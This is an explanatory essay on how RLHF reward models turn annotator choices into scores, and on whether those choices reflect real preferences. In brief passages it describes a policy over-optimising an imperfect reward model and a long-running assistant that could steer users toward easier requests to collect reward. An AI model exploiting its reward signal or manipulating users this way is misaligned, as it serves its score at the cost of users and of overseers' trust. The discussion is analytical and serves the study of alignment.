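# What reward models learn from human feedback, and which distortions of human preference they inherit

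## How human choices and ratings become a reward

A reward model is a function that gives each response to a prompt a single score. AI developers fit this function to human choices or ratings, then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it for qualities that people recognise but nobody can write down as a rule, such as a kind tone or a clear explanation. Annotators, often crowd workers, compare or rate the responses, and each recorded judgement is called a label.

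The meaning of the score is harder to establish. Annotators disagree with one another and choose for reasons they may not notice, and the developer then trains a system towards whatever the score happens to track. The steps that turn those choices into a score therefore affect what the system learns.

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces reinforcement learning from human feedback to work on control problems by Christiano and colleagues in 2017. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019 and had people choose from batches of four completions. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) switched to pairs and applied the method to summaries. By 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had used it for general question answering, and Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had used it for a chat assistant.

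### From a click to a label

Nathan Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o received the same request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Poem A describes the "endless wonders" of a small round bowl in neat couplets. Poem B rhymes loosely and plays on the old joke that a goldfish has a three-second memory, so every lap feels new. Neither poem can be checked against a correct answer. Suppose an annotator reads both and clicks on A.

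The training data now contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one, but not the reason for the choice. Perhaps the annotator likes regular rhyme, was tired of the memory joke, or read A first.

Besides choosing between two responses, annotators can rate or rank them. A rating scores a single response, say from 1 to 5. A ranking puts several responses in order, and developers often break it up into pairs, so that a ranking of four responses yields six comparisons. Comparisons can also record how strongly an annotator prefers one response. Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale with no neutral middle, so annotators had to favor one response, whereas the public leaderboard LMArena lets people declare a tie. According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on pairs and reduces graded preferences to "chosen" and "rejected", with any ratings stored separately. The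 label is then the same whether an annotator found the chosen response slightly better or far better.

### From labels to scores

To get from labels to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Then the probability that an annotator chooses A over B is

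$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%, and the probability climbs towards 100% as A's lead grows. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the corresponding loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. With $y^+$ for the chosen response and $y^-$ for the rejected one, it is

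$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log\Big(1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}\Big).$$

A comparison adds almost nothing to this sum when the chosen response already has a much higher score than the rejected one, but adds a lot when the rejected response has the higher score. Minimising the sum means finding the scores that make the observed labels most probable.

Now let 100 annotators compare the goldfish poems, and let 75 choose A. If $d$ is A's lead over B, the average loss per label is

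$$0.75\,\log(1+e^{-d}) + 0.25\,\log(1+e^{d}).$$

At $d=0$ this comes to 0.69. At $d=3$ it is 0.80, because the 25 people who chose B now count heavily against such a wide gap. The minimum, 0.56, lies where $\sigma(d) = 0.75$, and solving for $d$ gives

$$d = \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = \ln 3 \approx 1.10.$$

The fitted gap $d$ is the logarithm of the odds. If all 100 annotators had chosen A, no finite gap would minimize the loss. Every increase in $d$ would lower the loss further, and only the limits of the network or the training run would stop $d$ from growing.

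The labels determine only the difference between two responses' scores. Scores of 1.10 and 0 fit the data as well as 101.10 and 100, because a constant added to both cancels in the subtraction. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. A goldfish poem with a score of 5 is therefore not necessarily a better answer than a tax explanation with a score of 2. The scores also have no natural zero, so comparisons alone cannot show whether annotators thought both poems were good or both were bad.

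The assumption also determines what the model predicts for pairs that people never compared. Suppose 75% choose A over B, and 75% choose B over a third poem, C. The score gaps add up to $2\ln 3$, so the model predicts that 90% would choose A over C. If the true figure is 60%, no assignment of scores can reproduce all three percentages. In practice the reward model is a neural network, and annotators never see most responses. Halpern and colleagues point out that the model has to generalise to new responses, to new prompts, and from the annotators in the sample to everyone else.

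The 75% figure could mean that every annotator wavers and picks A three times out of four, or equally that three quarters of annotators firmly prefer A and one quarter firmly prefer B. The standard reading, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, treats conflicting labels as noisy observations of one shared truth, which suits the first case. When annotators disagree, as in the second, fitting the scores combines their votes. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, it ranks responses by Borda score, the probability that a random annotator prefers a response to a random alternative.

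### From scores to a new policy

A language model before preference training is a probability distribution over responses: for each prompt, some answers are likely and most are nearly impossible. This distribution is the base policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. Training changes it into a new policy $\pi$ that should score well without straying too far. In the standard formulation the developer maximises, on average over prompts,

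$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another, and is zero when the two are identical. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an estimate, and a policy trained only to maximise its score will find responses for which the estimate is wrong. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the penalty as the main tool used in practice against this over-optimisation.

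If training could reach the exact optimum, the result would be

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes one line. Substituting this $\pi^*$ into the definition of KL turns the objective into $\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, in which only the second term depends on $\pi$, and that term is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

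So training multiplies each response's old probability by an exponential in its score. The number β is the tilt strength. (Notation varies. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, puts β on the penalty, as many papers do, so that a large β there means little change.)

The goldfish poems show how much depends on β. Suppose the base policy writes A and B equally often. With β = 1, the gap of ln 3 makes A three times as likely as B, which matches the annotators' 75–25 split. With β = 5, A becomes 3⁵, or 243, times as likely as B, although a quarter of the annotators preferred B. The base policy matters too. If it wrote B ten times as often as A, β = 1 would give A only 23% of the probability the two share, while β = 5 would still give A 96%. Errors that look small in the reward model can therefore be large in the finished system. The arbitrary constant in the scores has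 no effect, because it multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by $Z(x)$.

Real training only approaches this optimum, and Song reviews the usual algorithms for doing so. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises the learned reward in small steps by capping how much each step may change the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

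Two methods skip part of this process. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. The developer solves the tilt formula for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a constant for each prompt, and substitutes this into the Bradley-Terry loss. DPO therefore still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption and inherits its faults. Best-of-N selection leaves the language model unchanged, draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

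### What developers combine in 2026

For many tasks, the reward now comes mainly from sources other than human comparisons. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two alternatives to RLHF. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for instance against the known solution to a mathematics problem. With rubrics, a language model judges the response on each criterion, and the developer combines the verdicts into one number. Song describes a broader shift from human to AI judges, for reasons of cost and consistency. Some of these judges work from written principles.

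For the model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's researchers ran reinforcement learning in 21 environments with verifiable rewards, including mathematics, code, safety and chat, then a separate stage for software engineering, and finally a stage of RLHF. The reward model was a version of Qwen3, a large language model, which they trained further on human preference data to follow stated principles. They used it throughout the 21-environment stage as well as in the RLHF stage. Its rewards are hard to classify as either "human" or "AI", because it was trained on human choices but then scored far more responses than any group of annotators could read.

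Other NVIDIA models combine these methods differently. In the RLHF stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the reward model compares every pair of responses sampled for a prompt. For chat data in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), researchers sampled several candidate responses and used a reward model to select the best for training, a method called best-of-N selection. For visual tasks, *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) reports using direct preference optimization (DPO) on responses that the developers had sorted by whether the final answer was correct. A method with "preference" in its name therefore doesn't necessarily use human preferences.

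The leading closed developers disclose less. Anthropic writes in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) that crowd workers help to improve its models through "preference selection", and that post-training aims at the values in Claude's constitution. Its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the text data. Neither statement gives proportions. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company's models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, but does not break down the rewards. OpenAI's fullest account is older. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published specification, and whether users like them, and adds that the relative weights of these signals shape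 the resulting behaviour. Human choices clearly still enter the training of current models, but their weight at Anthropic and OpenAI is unknown, and NVIDIA's disclosures are a poor basis for estimating it.

If the total reward is a weighted sum $\sum_k w_k r_k$, the exponential in the tilt formula splits into a product, and each signal acts with its own tilt strength $\beta w_k$. A bias in one signal survives in the mixture unless another signal opposes it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an example. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same problem without them. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Use of these words also grew in samples without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward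 had never applied. The formula for a single prompt doesn't predict this spread, which happens because one network answers all the prompts.

### Where a filter can act

A filter is any step that lets only part of what people value into the learned score. Filters are not always faults. For example, a developer may discard accidental clicks, or ask about accuracy but not charm. A filter can act in four places, and the goldfish poems pass through all of them.

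An annotator's temporary state can distort a label. Someone who generally values wit may still choose response A, which lacks the memory joke, after reading that joke for the tenth time that day. The label then reflects their fatigue rather than their general taste for wit.

The way annotators are questioned can distort the preferences they report. An annotator choosing between two poems can't express a preference for a third kind, and if the scale has no option for a tie, an annotator who is indifferent must still pick one. Instructions matter at least as much. Lambert notes that developers agree on detailed guidance with the firms that supply annotators, and that outsiders normally never see it. OpenAI's instructions from 2022, a rare public example, include pages of guidance on how to rank responses as helpful, truthful and harmless. The rankings of an annotator who follows such instructions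 partly reflect the instructions as well as the annotator's own preferences.

Developers then pool people's choices into a single score for each response. If 75 people prefer response A and 25 prefer response B, the scores don't show that the 25 had their own reasons for preferring B. Developers can discard more information before they fit the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments take a majority vote on each pair, so the 75–25 split is recorded as a win for A, just as a unanimous vote would be.

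Finally, developers correct the score. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, NVIDIA's researchers adjusted rewards for length and added a bonus for concise answers that were good enough. This correction keeps a preference for length out of the reward. It assumes that annotators who chose longer answers did not want the extra detail for its own sake.

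## What an annotator's choice is a preference about

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for feedback on a short story before entering it in a competition, and an annotator compares three responses. Response A is a witty, scathing critique. Response B praises the story warmly and suggests one small change. Response C lists the four scenes that don't work, without jokes. The annotator enjoys A most and thinks C would help the writer most. But under the guidelines she must favor encouraging responses, so she picks B, although she dislikes the rule.

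The training data now contains B over A and B over C. Her click was a choice, and it also expressed her judgement that B best meets the instructions. It did not express her desire to read A or her view that C was good for the writer. Her choice could also have differed from her judgement. If her hand had slipped, she would have chosen C while still judging that B fitted the guidelines better.

People use the word "preference" for all four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation and distinguishes total preferences, which take everything into account, from partial ones, which concern a single aspect. The annotator's click reflects a partial preference about encouragement. Training then raises the probability of responses like B as if her preference were total.

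### Choice and motive

One way around the problem is to define preference as choice. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed this in 1938, and economists call the approach revealed preference theory. In its simplest form, X is at least as good as Y for a person if they choose X from some set of options that also contains Y. The theory doesn't refer to mental states, but it requires choices to be consistent. If someone chooses X when Y is available, they must never choose Y and turn down X from another set that contains both. On this view, the annotator prefers B simply because they chose it.

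Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, objected that a choice alone doesn't show the motive behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dinner guest who declines the last apple in the bowl but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. Her choices break the consistency rule, although she likes apples equally in both cases. They make sense only to someone who knows she is being polite.

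In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen argued that a choice may be "a compromise among a variety of considerations" (quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments*, 2012), of which personal welfare is only one. He distinguished commitment from sympathy. Someone who helps a friend because the friend's pain upsets them acts from sympathy, and feels better for it. Someone who acts from commitment does what they think they should, even if they expect to be worse off. If a theorist defines a person's interests by whatever they choose, this difference disappears and everyone is selfish by definition. An annotator may follow the guideline because she is committed to doing the job properly or because she wants to keep the job, and her label is the same in either case.

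The reason for the annotator's choice matters because developers use her clicks to decide how a system should answer other people. If she chose B only because of the rule, her choice is no evidence that she, or the writer, would want B without it. Defenders of revealed preference can answer that economists often have good reason to ignore the causes of choice, because they only want to describe and predict it. A developer could ignore those causes too, if the aim were only to predict the same annotator's next click under the same guidelines.

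### Do preferences represent values?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) extends this worry to all work on aligning AI with human values. It criticises a "preferentist" approach, which assumes that preferences adequately represent values, that being rational means maximising the satisfaction of preferences, and that an AI system is aligned when it matches human preferences.

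They object to treating preferences as values because a preference only ranks things. Calling a response "helpful", "honest" or "funny" describes it as well as praising it, whereas calling it "preferred" gives no reason. In their account, people evaluate options by several such standards, weigh the standards against each other where they can, and then decide. A developer who sees only that an annotator chose B over C can't tell whether the annotator valued warmth, brevity or the absence of criticism, and these reasons would lead to different choices on the next pair.

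With more labels, a developer could vary warmth and length independently and estimate the weight of each. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much merit in this kind of approach, but doubt that values reduce to observable features. To judge whether a response is helpful, someone has to work out what the user was trying to do and whether the response got them closer to it.

The claim about rationality comes from expected utility theory, in which a rational agent gives every outcome a number and takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a rational agent needn't rank everything this way. They also point out that the theory doesn't determine which preferences are worth having. Someone who efficiently pursues a cruel aim, for example, still counts as rational under the theory.

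Maximisation also creates a practical problem for long-running assistants. Let the reward $R(s,c)$ depend on the situation $s$ and on a context $c$, such as the user's current instruction. A system that maximises the sum of $R$ over a long interaction gains by moving the user into contexts where reward is easy to get, for example by persuading people to ask for simpler things. The previous section's formula for a single response creates no such incentive, because the developer fixes the prompts. For longer interactions, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest systems that have no preference between sequences of contexts, though they concede that it is unclear how to engineer this at scale.

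Annotators mostly answer questions such as how well a response follows the instructions, rather than reporting what they want as users. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements, and a person can make one about something they have no use for, as when a vegetarian recognises a good steak knife. This is a problem for the idea of alignment as matching, which is still a standard way to describe RLHF. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), for example, describes RLHF's aim as minimising the divergence between true human preferences and the learned model of them. (Franklin is also an author of *Beyond Preferences*.)

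Asking users what they want may be the wrong question, even if they answer sincerely. In one of the paper's examples, most users say they would personally enjoy a language model that generates copyrighted stories. Their answers are a fair guide to their immediate enjoyment, but they leave out the claims of the copyright holders, so they are a poor guide to whether the model should generate such stories.

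Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead to align each system with normative standards that fit its role, and to have everyone with a stake negotiate those standards. A narrow tool would be held to the standards of its task. A general assistant would be held to the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't presume to know what a person wants, leaves hard choices to them, and may refuse to help them harm others. On this view, the annotator in the example did her job correctly, and her fondness for A was irrelevant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF already works like this in practice, even though Ouyang and colleagues described their method as aligning GPT-3 with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people".

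Under this proposal, preferences are still important as evidence of what good assistance requires. Nobody can write those requirements out in full, and comparisons are a practical way to convey them across thousands of cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept a single numerical reward in narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost. So the practical disagreement is smaller than the paper's title suggests. Both sides can fit a reward model to the same labels, but they disagree about which labels are mistaken. When an annotator's taste conflicts with a guideline, the label should follow the taste if the model is meant to learn what annotators want, and the guideline if it is meant to learn a standard.

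The proposal's weak point is who sets the standard. The annotator may be right that C would help the writer more. If so, the guideline is wrong, and a reward model that learns it perfectly will reproduce the error. The paper proposes that affected people negotiate the standards, but at present developers usually write the guidelines themselves.

Much of the alignment literature leaves open what an annotator's choice is a preference about. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most don't define values and use preferences as a stand-in for them. They also trace RLHF's central assumption to revealed preference theory. Their sample probably exaggerates the pattern, since they collected papers that cite four well-known works on training with human feedback. The sample also ends in 2024.

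### Outcomes, regret and beliefs

Annotators also compare parts of a longer task, such as two clips of a car driving or the opening moves of two software agents. The developer then has to decide whether a label is about what happened in the clip or about where it was heading. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, set out three possible readings. All of them keep the logistic form of the Bradley-Terry model. For clips $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$,

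$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2)]\big),$$

where α measures how consistently annotators choose the clip with the higher $G$. The readings differ in what $G$ adds up:

- **Return:** the rewards the agent collects during the clip, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards.
- **Regret:** how far each action falls short of the best one available, $\sum_t \gamma^t A^*(s_t,a_t)$.
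- **Belief:** how good each action is for the agent the annotator has in mind, $\sum_t \gamma^t A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t,a_t)$.

The advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then following policy $\pi$, minus the expected total from following $\pi$ from the start. For the optimal policy, $A^*$ is zero for the best action and negative for every other. An action's regret is how far its $A^*$ falls below zero. The belief reading replaces the optimal policy with $\pi_{\text{belief}}$, the annotator's guess at how the agent will behave after training.

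The paper's main example is a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff edge or by a long, safe road. Suppose each minute subtracts 1 point, arriving adds 10, falling off subtracts 20, and α and γ are both 1. The cliff road takes two minutes and the safe road takes five. An annotator sees the first minute of each drive, and in both clips the car is still on the road at the end.

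If annotators judge by return, each clip is worth −1, so they should split evenly. If they judge by regret, they assume perfect driving from then on. The cliff road is worth −2 + 10 = 8 in total and the safe road −5 + 10 = 5, so the cliff road has no regret and the safe road has a regret of 3. About 95% of annotators should choose the cliff clip, since σ(3) ≈ 0.95.

Now let annotators believe that the car will fall off the cliff road with probability $p$ in the second minute. That road is then worth

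$$-2 + 10(1-p) - 20p = 8 - 30p.$$

At $p = 0.1$ it is worth 5, the same as the safe road. At $p = 0.2$ it is worth 2, and about 95% of annotators should choose the safe clip. The labels have reversed, even though the clips and the annotators' goals have not changed.

A developer has to work backwards from labels to rewards. Suppose 95% of annotators chose the cliff clip because they trusted the car. A developer who reads the labels as return will conclude that a minute beside the cliff is worth about 3 points more than a minute on the safe road. The learned reward then favors driving near cliffs, when annotators only wanted the car to arrive sooner. A developer who reads the labels as regret will conclude that the cliff road is the better route for a perfect driver. But if the real car falls one time in five, the cliff road earns 2 points on average, when the safe road would have earned 5.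 Annotators can also be too cautious. If they expect falls from a car that never falls, their labels will send it the long way round, where it earns 3 points less.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compares the return and regret readings. With unlimited labels that follow the regret model, the fitted reward identifies the set of optimal policies. The return model lacks that guarantee, even when the labels follow it. The regret model also gave better results on labels from real people.

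Dandekar and colleagues show that annotators who assume a perfect agent can still give misleading labels when the real agent has limits. In their simulation, an agent crossed a small grid with cliffs and acted randomly some fraction of the time, while simulated annotators assumed a fraction that could differ from the true one. When the agent acted randomly half the time, labels from annotators who assumed a flawless agent led to an average return of −8.45, against −7.36 with the correct assumption. One exception was at 10% randomness, where assuming a flawless agent gave a higher average return, 3.11 against 1.47.

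They also proved a limit on how much expected return the agent can lose, in a simplified case where labels contain no noise and the trained agent follows all of them. If annotators misjudge the value of one action by δ, the agent loses at most δ/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9, that is ten times the original error, so the guarantee is loose for long tasks.

To see whether real annotators think this way, Dandekar and colleagues showed people a video of a simulated car driving well, a video of it crashing, or no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. Each group had 46 people after exclusions, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015, a small effect), but neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. The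 crash video also lowered people's opinion of the car's skills, judging by GPT-4's ratings of their written comments. The study can't rule out that seeing a crash simply makes people more cautious about driving in general. Still, the researchers recommend showing annotators a representative sample of what the agent currently does before asking for labels, which takes little effort.

### Separating preferences from errors

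An annotator's mistaken belief about a car is one of many kinds of error people make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

In their set-up, a reward function $R$ represents what a person wants, and a planner $p$ turns those wants into actions. The planner contains all of the person's skill and bias. The result is a policy $\pi = p(R)$, which gives the person's action in every situation. The observer knows $\pi$ completely and tries to recover $R$.

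Any reward $R$ fits the person's policy $\pi$, because there is a planner that ignores its input and always produces $\pi$. Further observation can't help, because the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by choosing the simplest explanation, which Armstrong and Mindermann measure by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Take any sensible pair $(p, R)$ and define a reversed planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

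$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

A person who wants $R$ and pursues it fairly well behaves exactly like a person who wants the opposite and pursues it badly. The second description needs only a few extra symbols, so preferring simpler explanations can't rule it out. Some absurd explanations, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way, are about as short as any explanation can be. "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" argues, without a proof, that the realistic explanation is longer because it must include the exact size of each human bias.

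The same reversal applies to reward models. Since

$$\sigma\big(r_A - r_B\big) = \sigma\big(-[(-r_A) - (-r_B)]\big),$$

annotators who tend to pick the response with the higher score produce the same labels as annotators with the opposite scores who tend to pick the lower one. Developers never notice the ambiguity because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that people choose what they value more often than not. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a normative assumption. It concerns what counts as reasonable behaviour, and no amount of observation can supply it.

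They illustrate the point with a poker hand. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think the odds favor her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he has the cards. These opposite motives lead to the same call. An observer could normally tell which one she has by watching her play when she knows Bob's hand, but only by assuming that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

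Treating an annotator's choice as a preference for the chosen response, rather than against it, takes only the mild assumption that people asked to pick the better response mostly try to. This assumption doesn't separate a consistent error from a real preference. An annotator who always mistakes a confident tone for accuracy gives the same labels as one who simply likes confidence, and the reward model will score confident answers higher in both cases. To tell these annotators apart, a developer needs a further assumption, such as that people's choices are closer to what they want after they check the facts.

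Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a more general assumption, resource rationality, under which people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. It makes some errors more plausible than others and gives more weight to choices that people thought about for longer, so it might avoid the problem of the reversed reward. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered a version that explains biases as sensible responses to ancestral environments. They thought it would be extremely difficult to carry out, and objected that it treats what evolution selected for as if it were what people want. That objection is weaker when the limits are ones that psychologists can measure in people today, such as how much of two long answers an annotator can remember.

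## Whether annotators have the preferences they report

Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of distinguishing what people want from the mistakes they make arises only if people want something. But annotators have to fill in the form even when they have no view, and survey researchers and psychologists have known for decades that people readily answer questions they have no view on.

An annotator's label may not reflect a settled preference. The annotator may have no opinion on the matter but answer anyway, which is called a non-attitude. They may form a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind, which is called a constructed preference. The label may also be a measurement artefact, as when the annotator misreads the scale or skips the text.

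### Answers without an opinion

In 1956, 1958 and 1960, researchers asked the same Americans the same political questions. The political scientist Philip Converse found that on a typical policy question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two consecutive surveys, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from coin flips. He doubted that people had changed their minds, because the totals for each side barely moved and answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. Real changes of mind should accumulate over time. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews the debate that followed.

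Converse proposed that some people held fixed opinions and everyone else answered at random. If a share $s$ of the public has a fixed opinion and the rest flip coins, the share who take the same side twice is

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2}.$$

Setting this to 13/20 gives $s = 0.3$, so 70% of people would have no opinion on a typical question. The model fitted the question about the government's role in electric power and housing almost perfectly, and the others less well.

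Other political scientists reanalysed the data and blamed the questions. They argued that someone with a stable attitude can still give different answers, because a vague question measures that attitude imprecisely and passing moods affect the answer. Smith thought both camps distinguished too sharply between having an attitude and having none, since many people have weak or confused views, and some have no view beforehand but give a sincere answer on the spot.

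Still, many survey answers do seem to be non-attitudes. Smith reports that when a question explicitly offers "don't know", the share of people who pick it typically rises by 20 to 25 percentage points. In one 1978 experiment it rose from 4.7% to 22.4%. If an annotation form lacks that option, guesses from people who would have picked it enter the training data as preferences.

### Preferences made while answering

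People's sincere answers can also depend on the form of the question. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had 261 male undergraduates choose between two bets and later put a price on each bet separately. One bet in each pair gave a high chance of a modest win, and the other a lower chance of a bigger win. The students often chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little, whereas people choosing between two bets have no such starting point.

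One student's answers show how stable a reversal can be. Bet A gave him 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points, and otherwise he lost 150. Bet B gave him 35 chances in 36 of winning 400, and otherwise he lost 100. On average the bets are worth almost the same, 385 and 386 points. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's record of the session, he chose B all three times. He also priced each bet three times, putting A at 500, 650 and 550 points and B at 400 every time. Asking him again would probably have confirmed both answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic found similar reversals among the patrons of a Las Vegas casino in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

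Annotators who rate responses one at a time are doing something like pricing, while those who compare two are choosing. If the same kind of reversal happens with chatbot responses, the format a developer picks will partly determine which response scores higher.

Wording can have a similar effect. In *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. Of 152 students, 72% preferred a programme that would save 200 people for certain to one with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options were described in terms of deaths instead of lives saved, most people preferred the gamble. These shifts were predictable, which matters when a developer pools many answers.

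A framing effect can be hard to classify. It reflects a constructed preference if the wording draws attention to something the person cares about. It is closer to a measurement artefact if the person misunderstands the options because of the wording, which a clearer question would fix.

### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for these problems in human feedback by reanalysing two datasets. In the first, from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people rated chatbot responses, and each rating is linked to a profile of the rater. In the second, from *PluriHarms* (2026), people in the United States rated how harmful various prompts were. Most preference datasets can't be used for this, because the same annotator rarely judges the same item twice.

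The researchers searched for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36%) were.

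Both counts include differences that may be reasonable. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs from PRISM, the two responses differed, so the annotator may have thought one was better. Only the other 65 pairs had identical responses.

The 673 pairs of ratings from PluriHarms come from seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. One researcher judged that three of the prompt pairs made the same request in different words, and that each of the other four had one prompt that was more harmful. For example, a question about the personal details a school keeps on its pupils should score higher than one about how it records grades. Going by the definitions and percentages in the paper's appendix, annotators scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in 106 cases, as the researcher expected. The total of 240 includes these cases, and without them it falls to 134, or 20% of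 the 673 pairs.

The three pairs of equivalent prompts are a cleaner test. In 71% of cases the two scores were within 15 points, but in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Somebody still had to decide that the two requests were equivalent, and another reader might find one more alarming than the other.

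Ghafouri and colleagues then took the 44 inconsistent cases from PRISM in which one person had rated the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. They sorted them by hand:

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello", which one person rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
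| Measurement artefact | 4 | A response that merely repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

It's hard to imagine what preference the greeting scores could reflect. The scores for the Kanye West answer could reflect one, because a reader can see that answer as balanced one day and evasive the next.

The table doesn't show how common non-attitudes are, since the researchers picked these 44 cases because they were inconsistent. The classification also relies heavily on their judgement. They called a case a non-attitude when they could think of no plausible reason for a preference, so it is unsurprising that they put all 18 inconsistencies about greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in that category. Some of these annotators may have had reasons. For example, one person gave 100 and then 50 to a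 "You're welcome" message about some useful tips. Annotators in PRISM rated each turn as part of a conversation, so this person may have been judging the tips.

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeating a question will never reveal that two annotators interpret it differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting, each can still answer consistently every time.

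### How inconsistency changes harm verdicts

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms, but they leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. For this result, they used a different measure of inconsistency, which divides the variance of an annotator's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected from a random selection of that annotator's ratings. Annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the others.

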